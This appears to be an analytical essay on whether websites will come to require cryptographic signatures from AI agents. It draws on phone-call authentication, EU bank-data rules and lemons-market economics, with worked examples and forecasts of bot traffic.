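Web Bot Auth keys are about as cheap as Let's Encrypt certificates, but they are of little use on Cloudflare's network without Cloudflare's approval. Every major browser accepts a Let's Encrypt certificate without an application or a review of the site's purpose. A blogger also gives up little privacy by proving she controls her blog's domain, because the blog is already public, whereas the browsing of someone who signs her own agent's requests is not.

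### Phone calls: robocallers sign too

American scammers used to display any number they liked on caller ID, often a local one or a bank's. The phone industry set up a call-signing system called STIR/SHAKEN in 2018, and Congress ordered its adoption in December 2019. Large phone companies had to start signing calls by 30 June 2021, and the last major deadline for smaller ones came two years later.

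FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telephone regulator, describes how phone companies authenticate calls. The caller's phone company signs the number together with a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C usually means it is passing on a call from elsewhere. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The signature identifies the phone company, not the caller, so it resembles an operator's signature on an agent's request.

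Call authentication has barely affected the number of robocalls. YouMail, which sells robocall blocking, estimated 47.8 billion in 2018, as AARP reports, and about 58 billion in 2019. The number fell to 45.9 billion in 2020, during the pandemic (Fortune (2021)). Since then it has stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion a year, and it was 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

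These totals include appointment reminders and other wanted calls. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) puts scam and telemarketing calls alone at an average of 2.56 billion a month for the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024 and slightly above the 2019 level. But the 2019 breakdown that AARP published works out to about 2.8 billion a month, which would make the 2025 figure slightly lower than 2019's. On either comparison, scam and telemarketing calls did not fall much between 2019 and 2025.

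Complaint numbers look more encouraging. Americans made 3.43 million robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission in the year to September 2021, fewer than 1.2 million in each of 2023 and 2024, and 1.60 million in 2025 (FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025)). Complaints may have fallen since 2021 because phone companies block or label more calls before anyone answers, which signatures help them do, and people may also have tired of complaining.

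The effect is weak partly because many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reported that a record 54.8% of calls arrived signed, more than five years after the first deadline. Calls lose their signatures when they pass through older parts of the phone network that don't use internet technology. In 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers carried a verified signature, compared with only 17.5% between smaller ones, according to TNS (2026), which sells call analysis.

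The grades are also unreliable, because the company that assigns them earns money from the calls. In July 2026, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 98.6% of all the calls they signed (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026)). In August the figure was 71%. Across the whole network, the grades still give some indication of which calls are robocalls, which made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C.

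The rules required phone companies to sign calls but did not require anyone to refuse unsigned ones. The FCC did not propose a ban on accepting unsigned internet calls until May 2026.

Phone companies pay between $450 and $97,500 a year in fees to take part, depending on their size. In 2025, the industry body that runs the scheme withdrew signing rights from 99 companies for unpaid fees and from another 99 for missing financial data, and 60 of these companies later returned (STI-GA, 2026). It gives no number for companies expelled for grading calls falsely. In August 2025, the FCC cut 1,388 companies off from the network for deficient filings. Customers of those companies could lose service without having done anything wrong.

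Until 2025, a small phone company could have its calls signed with another company's certificate, much as a start-up's agent can browse under Browserbase's signature. An FCC order ended this practice, and more than 550 companies joined the call-signing scheme in 2025, most of them in four months. The smallest companies paid $450 a year for something a supplier had previously handled.

In May the FCC proposed making phone companies collect much more information about every company that hands them calls, including office addresses, copies of executives' identity documents and the names of owners with 10% or more. Sixteen groups have objected to the agency's wider robocall plan on privacy grounds, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026). In November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access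 to US numbers, partly over espionage (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). If signatures fail to stop bad agents, websites and CDNs may similarly ask for more identification instead of abandoning authentication.

However, phone companies are registered businesses that the FCC can disconnect, while nobody can disconnect an agent's operator from the web.

### Bank data: a licence in exchange for entry

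European budgeting apps and payment start-ups used to log in to bank accounts with their customers' passwords and copy the data, a practice known as screen scraping. Banks could not tell these logins from the customers' own. JPMorgan now objects to AI agents that log in this way.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), in force since January 2016, required services that access bank accounts to get authorisation from a regulator. From 14 September 2019, they also had to identify themselves to banks with certificates from approved issuers. In return, they gained a right of access. According to Finextra, the European Banking Authority (EBA) told banks that they must give a service with a valid certificate access to the account it specifies. Banks also may not demand any registration beyond what security technically requires, which EBA guidance treats as an obstacle. Amazon has no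 such obligation to give Muse access.

Screen scraping was the hardest part to settle. The EBA proposed banning it in February 2017, which caused uproar among established start-ups (Finextra's *European Commission calls on EBA to rethink screen scraping ban*). An article in Electronic Payments International instead called the practice "permitted automated direct access", since the customer had agreed to it, and argued against letting banks block this route and require a separate one that they would build themselves. Meta defends Muse with a very similar argument.

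The European Commission asked the EBA to reconsider, and the final rules were a compromise. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a bank could build a separate interface for outside services or let them use its ordinary website, but the services had to identify themselves either way. The rules therefore made anonymous scraping of payment accounts illegal but still allowed automated use of pages meant for people. They also introduced two-factor login, which made a stored password much less useful. The rules did not cover savings and investment accounts.

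The effect on competition is less clear. The directive explicitly aimed to increase it, according to EBA (2022). A company that starts payments for customers needs insurance and €50,000 of capital, while one that only reads account data needs insurance and registration. That is manageable for a funded start-up but not for a hobbyist, and the system has no certificate for a customer who writes a program to read her own account. ETPPA's *The Unintended Consequences of PSD2 RTS* (2019), from the services' trade association, warned that the new rules would destabilise their market. But PSD2 also required banks to let in licensed services, which they could previously try to block. The rules probably helped companies that could afford a licence at the expense of those that couldn't.

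Certificates also made it possible to exclude many honest companies at once. Britain had no issuer, as UK Finance notes, so British services used certificates from the EU. In July 2020 the EBA announced that these would be revoked at the end of the year because of Brexit (OBIE, *eIDAS Detail*, 2021). The services would have lost access to their customers' accounts if the British regulator had not changed its rules to accept another kind of certificate.

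### Which conditions mattered?

| | Email | Websites | US phone calls | EU bank data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Forged senders, spam | Eavesdropping | Faked numbers, robocalls | Apps using customers' passwords |
| Enforcer | Gmail and Yahoo | Browser makers | Congress and the FCC | EU law and regulators |
| From standard to requirement | About 17 years | About 23 years, to a warning | About 3 years | 18 months |
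| Cost | Almost nothing | Hundreds of dollars a year, then free | $450–$97,500 a year in fees | Licence, insurance, certificate |
| Did abuse fall? | Unauthenticated mail did | Yes, but not phishing | Little, though complaints halved | Probably, for payment accounts |
| Who lost access? | Some small mail servers | Very few sites | Companies with deficient filings | Unlicensed services |

Laws produced requirements much faster than companies did, but a fast requirement can have little effect, as the phone rules show. Email and websites took so long mostly because for years nobody with enough power insisted on authentication. Web Bot Auth is unfinished and no law requires it, so it could easily take as long as DKIM did to become mandatory. But a large CDN or card network that chose to require it could probably move about as fast as Gmail did in 2023.

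Authentication requirements worked best when the company checking the proof also suffered from the abuse. Gmail's users complain to Gmail about spam, but a phone company whose customers make robocalls is paid for those calls and decides how far to vouch for the callers. Web Bot Auth is closer to email, because websites judge the agents that visit them. Schemes in which an operator such as Meta vouches for its own users are closer to the phone system, because the operator would be judging people whose business it wants to keep.

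Small operators kept their access where proof was free and automatic, as with website certificates, or where the strictest rules applied only above a threshold, as with bulk email. Cloudflare used to do the reverse, verifying only bots that met a traffic minimum. A website that borrowed Gmail's approach would require signatures only from agents that sent it a lot of traffic, and TableWatch would never send any restaurant enough to need one.

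When people send an email, make a call or check a bank balance through an app, a company authenticates the software for them, and none of the four systems required ordinary people to do this themselves. Someone running a local agent has no company to do it. The closest precedent is people who ran their own mail servers, and they often ended up using a large provider.

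## Would distrust spread once some agents can prove themselves?

Websites can also come to require authentication without a regulator or a large company ordering it. If the operators of good agents start to sign their requests, unsigned visits will come from fewer good agents and just as many bad ones. A website that once tolerated unsigned visits may then lose more from them than it gains, even though no visitor has changed its behaviour.

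### Used cars and boxes of apples

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this process in the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars keep them rather than sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and pushes the price down further.

In Akerlof's numerical example, nobody trades, although buyers value every car more than its owner does. If his figures are converted to pounds, owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly between zero and £2,000, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much. At a price of £1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth £500 to its owner and £750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay £1,000. The same problem arises at any other price.

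Akerlof's sellers can't prove that their cars are good, but Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. A seller has a box that may hold up to 100 apples. He can print a number on it or leave it blank, but he can't lie. A sensible buyer assumes that a blank box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by printing "at least three". The seller expects this and prints the true number.

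Economists call this result unravelling. With many sellers, those with the fullest boxes label them first. That makes the unlabelled boxes look worse, so the next sellers label theirs, and so on until only the empty boxes are unlabelled. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism" towards anything left out.

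Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for complete unravelling: disclosure is free, and everyone knows that the seller has the information. Signing is nearly free, but the second condition fails for agents because websites can't assume that every agent has a key it can use. TableWatch may be waiting for a CDN to approve its key, and a woman running OpenClaw may not want a key that identifies her everywhere. A missing signature is therefore weaker evidence of something to hide than a blank apple box.

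It can also do more harm to honest visitors. Honest apple sellers can all label their boxes, but some useful agents can't sign, so websites will judge them by the average of the unsigned group. Akerlof saw the same problem in hiring, where an employer who can't tell which members of a disadvantaged group are qualified may reject them all.

### A thousand unsigned visits

Suppose a website gets 1,000 unsigned agent visits a day. Of these, 700 are useful and earn the site 10 cents each, while 300 are abusive and cost it 15 cents each. The site can't tell them apart. Then the operators behind 400 of the useful visits start signing them.

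| Unsigned visits | Useful | Abusive | Gain from admitting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone signs | 700 | 300 | $70 − $45 = $25 |
| After 400 useful visitors sign | 300 | 300 | $30 − $45 = −$15 |

The site now earns the most by serving the 400 signed visits, which are worth $40, and refusing the rest. It makes $15 a day more than before. The 300 useful visitors who could not sign lose access, although their behavior has not changed.

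The change comes suddenly. It takes 450 useful visits to cover the cost of 300 abusive ones, so the first 250 agents to sign have no effect on those that don't, but the 251st makes refusing unsigned agents profitable. Websites could therefore admit unsigned agents for years and then switch to refusing them within months. The low refusal rate for unfamiliar bots in October 2026 is weak evidence of the rate in 2028.

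The unsigned group could also shrink more than it does in this example, because Meta and OpenAI could move most of the known agent traffic into the signed group by themselves.

Abusive visitors can sign too. If 100 of the 300 did so, the unsigned group would break even, with $30 of gains and $30 of costs. But the site could no longer trust a signature alone. It would start to favour names it knew or names on a list, and an honest newcomer with a valid signature would again be treated as a stranger. Akerlof expected brand names, licences and similar institutions to relieve the lemons problem, but warned that they tend to concentrate power.

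Signing can also keep a site open. If abusive visits rose from 300 to 500 and nobody could sign, admitting everyone would lose the site $5 a day, so it would refuse all 700 useful visitors. With signatures it could still serve 400 of them. South has this danger in mind when he writes that protecting the open web from "lockdown" will require robust authentication of agents. Signing could shut out 300 useful visitors or preserve access for 400, depending on how bad abuse would have become without it.

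### When the site can't see who is missing a signature

Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer notices when the salesman withholds information. A website often can't tell when an agent is withholding proof of who runs it, because people's browsers also send unsigned requests.

Suppose the site also gets 9,000 visits a day from people, worth 10 cents each. If it refused every unsigned visit, it would give up $900 to save $15, so it needs a detector to pick out the agents. A detector that caught half of the 600 unsigned agents, good and bad alike, would save $7.50. If it also stopped 1% of the people by mistake, the site would lose $9, more than the detector saved.

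The detector would probably catch a smaller share of bad agents than good ones, because fraudsters have the most reason to hide and an agent can already get past most refusals by using a browser's name. If it caught 200 useful agents and 100 abusive ones, the site would lose $5 by refusing them. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent*, complains that current defences "filter for honesty rather than for risk". He runs Encore AI, which builds agents, so he wants websites to admit them, but the arithmetic supports his point wherever agents can easily disguise themselves.

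Some sites will not check signatures. To them, the 400 signed visits look like all the others, and the whole group is still worth $25. Operators gain nothing by signing for a site that doesn't check, so each side may wait for the other to start. A CDN can end the wait by starting to check signatures for millions of sites at once.

### What a refusal costs

In the example, a useful visit is worth 10 cents whatever happens after a refusal. If the agent's user then visits the site herself, the refusal costs the site less than 10 cents. If she buys from a competitor and stays there, it costs more. If a useful visit were worth 15 cents, the site would break even on the 300 useful and 300 abusive visitors who remain unsigned.

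Ginzburg expects sites that refuse agents to lose business. He argues that an agent that can't finish a booking on one site will finish it on another, which is very plausible. He adds that the agent may remember which site worked, though this applies to agents that keep a memory. He also claims that developers train agents on sites where tasks can be completed, so future agents will ignore sites that refuse them, but he gives no evidence for this.

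He is also right that websites seldom find out about these losses. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could reveal a fact to another or withhold it. Players withheld bad news, and many of those who were told nothing were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. Websites get plenty of feedback about abuse, since a fraudulent order leads to a disputed payment, but little about the customers whose agents they turned away. They will probably learn to distrust unsigned agents faster than they learn that they distrust them too much.

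A site can also test visitors instead of refusing them. If a test stopped 80% of abusive visits and 20% of useful ones, 240 useful and 60 abusive visits would remain, worth $15 to the site. A site with a test that good should keep admitting unsigned agents.

### Reading, logging in and paying

Whether distrust spreads depends mostly on how much harm one bad visit can do compared with the value of a good one. The figures below are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

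| Action | Gain from a useful visit | Loss from an abusive visit | Refusing pays once the abusive share passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a menu | 10 cents | 1 cent | 91% |
| Logging in | $1 | $99 | 1% |
| Buying a tent | $30 | $170 | 15% |

If each abusive visit costs a site only a cent, 300 of them cost $3, and refusing unsigned visitors would make sense only once 670 of the 700 useful visitors signed. This suggests that distrust is unlikely to spread this way among sites whose pages are cheap to serve. It could spread among sites that lose more when someone copies their pages, such as publishers, though many of those sites also object to signed agents.

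**Logging in.** When agents log in, a site can lose far more than it gains, but it has trouble detecting them. Ginzburg writes that agents had logged in to bank customers' accounts with real passwords, so banks spent two weeks in October finding them from traces such as device details and where a visitor clicked. A site can also use what it knows about its customers. Akerlof describes village moneylenders who could safely lend to people a city bank would have refused, because they knew the borrowers. Similarly, a shop might accept an unsigned agent in an account with ten years of ordinary orders, perhaps after sending a code to the customer's phone.

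Field evidence also suggests that agents with a good record may not need to prove anything. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), the top business schools are the least likely to publish their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them, while those with slightly lower ratings do.

Distrust could still spread in another way to agents that log in with a password. Once a bank offers customers a way to give an agent limited access, it has less reason to tolerate agents that use a password, and those that still do will look worse. That stage is some way off, as Encore's agents visited more than 1,500 organisations and found that only 1% let a customer approve an agent for a limited task and later withdraw approval.

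**Paying.** Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders a month from agents, and 50 are fraudulent. It makes $28,500 on the honest orders and loses $8,500 on the fraudulent ones, so it keeps accepting orders from agents. If the agents behind 700 of the honest orders then register with a card network, the unregistered orders are 250 honest ones and the same 50 frauds. The fraudulent share of unregistered orders is now 17%, up from 5%, and the shop loses $1,000 a month on them.

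A card network could speed the spread of distrust by no longer holding shops liable for fraud on registered agents' orders. Shops would then press agents to register. But unregistered agents can still use ordinary card forms, so a shop that refused them would mostly turn away those that disclosed they were agents.

### What forecasters have predicted

The traffic forecasts below that give dates come from one company, Cloudflare. OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) reports one by its chief executive, Matthew Prince, and TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports another by its finance chief, Thomas Seifert. Brady's *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (2026) reports that Prince also wants AI companies to pay for their bots' traffic.

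| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | South, for the OpenID Foundation | Keeping the web open will require robust authentication of agents | The foundation sets identity standards | No date or measure to check |
| October 2025 | IETF working group | Its authentication standard will be ready for approval in April 2026 | It is writing the standard | Missed |
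| March 2026 | Prince | Bot traffic could exceed human traffic by 2027 | Cloudflare sells bot management | Happened by June 2026 |
| August 2026 | Seifert | In five years, non-human traffic will be up to 1,000 times human traffic | The same | Due in 2031 |
| October 2026 | Ginzburg | Agents will send customers away from sites that refuse them | His company builds agents | No figure to check |

Bots overtook people online sooner than Prince had forecast. He first expected this at the end of 2027 and then in early 2027, according to FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026). By early June 2026, 57.5% of requests were automated, as Tyson (2026) reports in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. These figures count crawlers as well as agents.

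Seifert said that his forecast assumed current trends would continue, and that he had been wrong before. The result depends heavily on which trend he means. FlowingData puts the automated share of requests at 30% nine months before June. If that figure is comparable with the later ones, automated requests rose from 0.4 to 1.4 for every human request, and at that pace the ratio would pass 1,000 within five years. But between early June and late August, the share rose only from 57.5% to about 60%, a pace that would lead to roughly 14 automated requests for every human one in 2031. A single summer is too short to show which pace will hold, but 1,000 looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

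More traffic also doesn't mean more sales. In Prince's example, a person shopping for a camera checks five shops, while her agent might check 5,000 sites, but she buys one camera either way. If the shop that sells it makes $30, the average visit is worth $6 when she does the checking and 0.6 cents when her agent does. Serving a page could then cost more than the average visit brings in, so reading would no longer be the easy case in the table above. But a signed agent that checks 5,000 shops burdens them as much as an unsigned one, so shops would have reason to limit both.

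The IETF missed its deadline, and agent traffic can grow faster than expected. Websites may therefore have to decide how to treat unsigned agents before a signing standard is finished.

### Signs that would change the forecast

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| A large CDN refuses unsigned agents by default and admits signed ones | Cloudflare's stated default blocks unverified bots, but few sites behind it refused an unfamiliar name | Reading and logging in |
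| A card network bars unregistered agents, or gives shops better terms for registered ones | Ordinary card forms still work for unregistered agents | Paying |
| Meta signs every Muse request | It signs some | All three |
| More sites refuse bots with unfamiliar names | 5.7% of popular sites did in October | Reading |
| Banks offer limited access for agents, then ban agents that use passwords | Very few organisations offer such access | Logging in |
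| Browsers and CDNs adopt anonymous tokens | PACT is a draft | All three, by giving unnamed agents another way in |

A default is evidence that this distrust is spreading only if it treats signed agents better than unsigned ones, which Cloudflare's plan for September would not have done. The plan is also a reason not to draw conclusions from a rule before it takes effect.

The share of agent traffic that carries a signature deserves more attention than it gets, because it should rise before refusals do. In the worked example, the site's policy stays the same until the 251st useful visitor signs, so watching the policy would give no earlier warning. A CDN could easily publish this share.

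Refusals are also easy to measure. Chen and colleagues need about two hours on a single 16-core computer to test the most popular sites, and they plan to release their code. They suggest adding signed requests to later surveys. The most informative survey would send each site the same request twice, with and without a signature from an operator that the large CDNs recognise. If the gap between the two refusal rates widened from one survey to the next, distrust of unsigned agents would be spreading. If most known agents were signing and the gap stayed small for a year, the lemons argument would probably be wrong about agents reading sites, though it could still hold for purchases.
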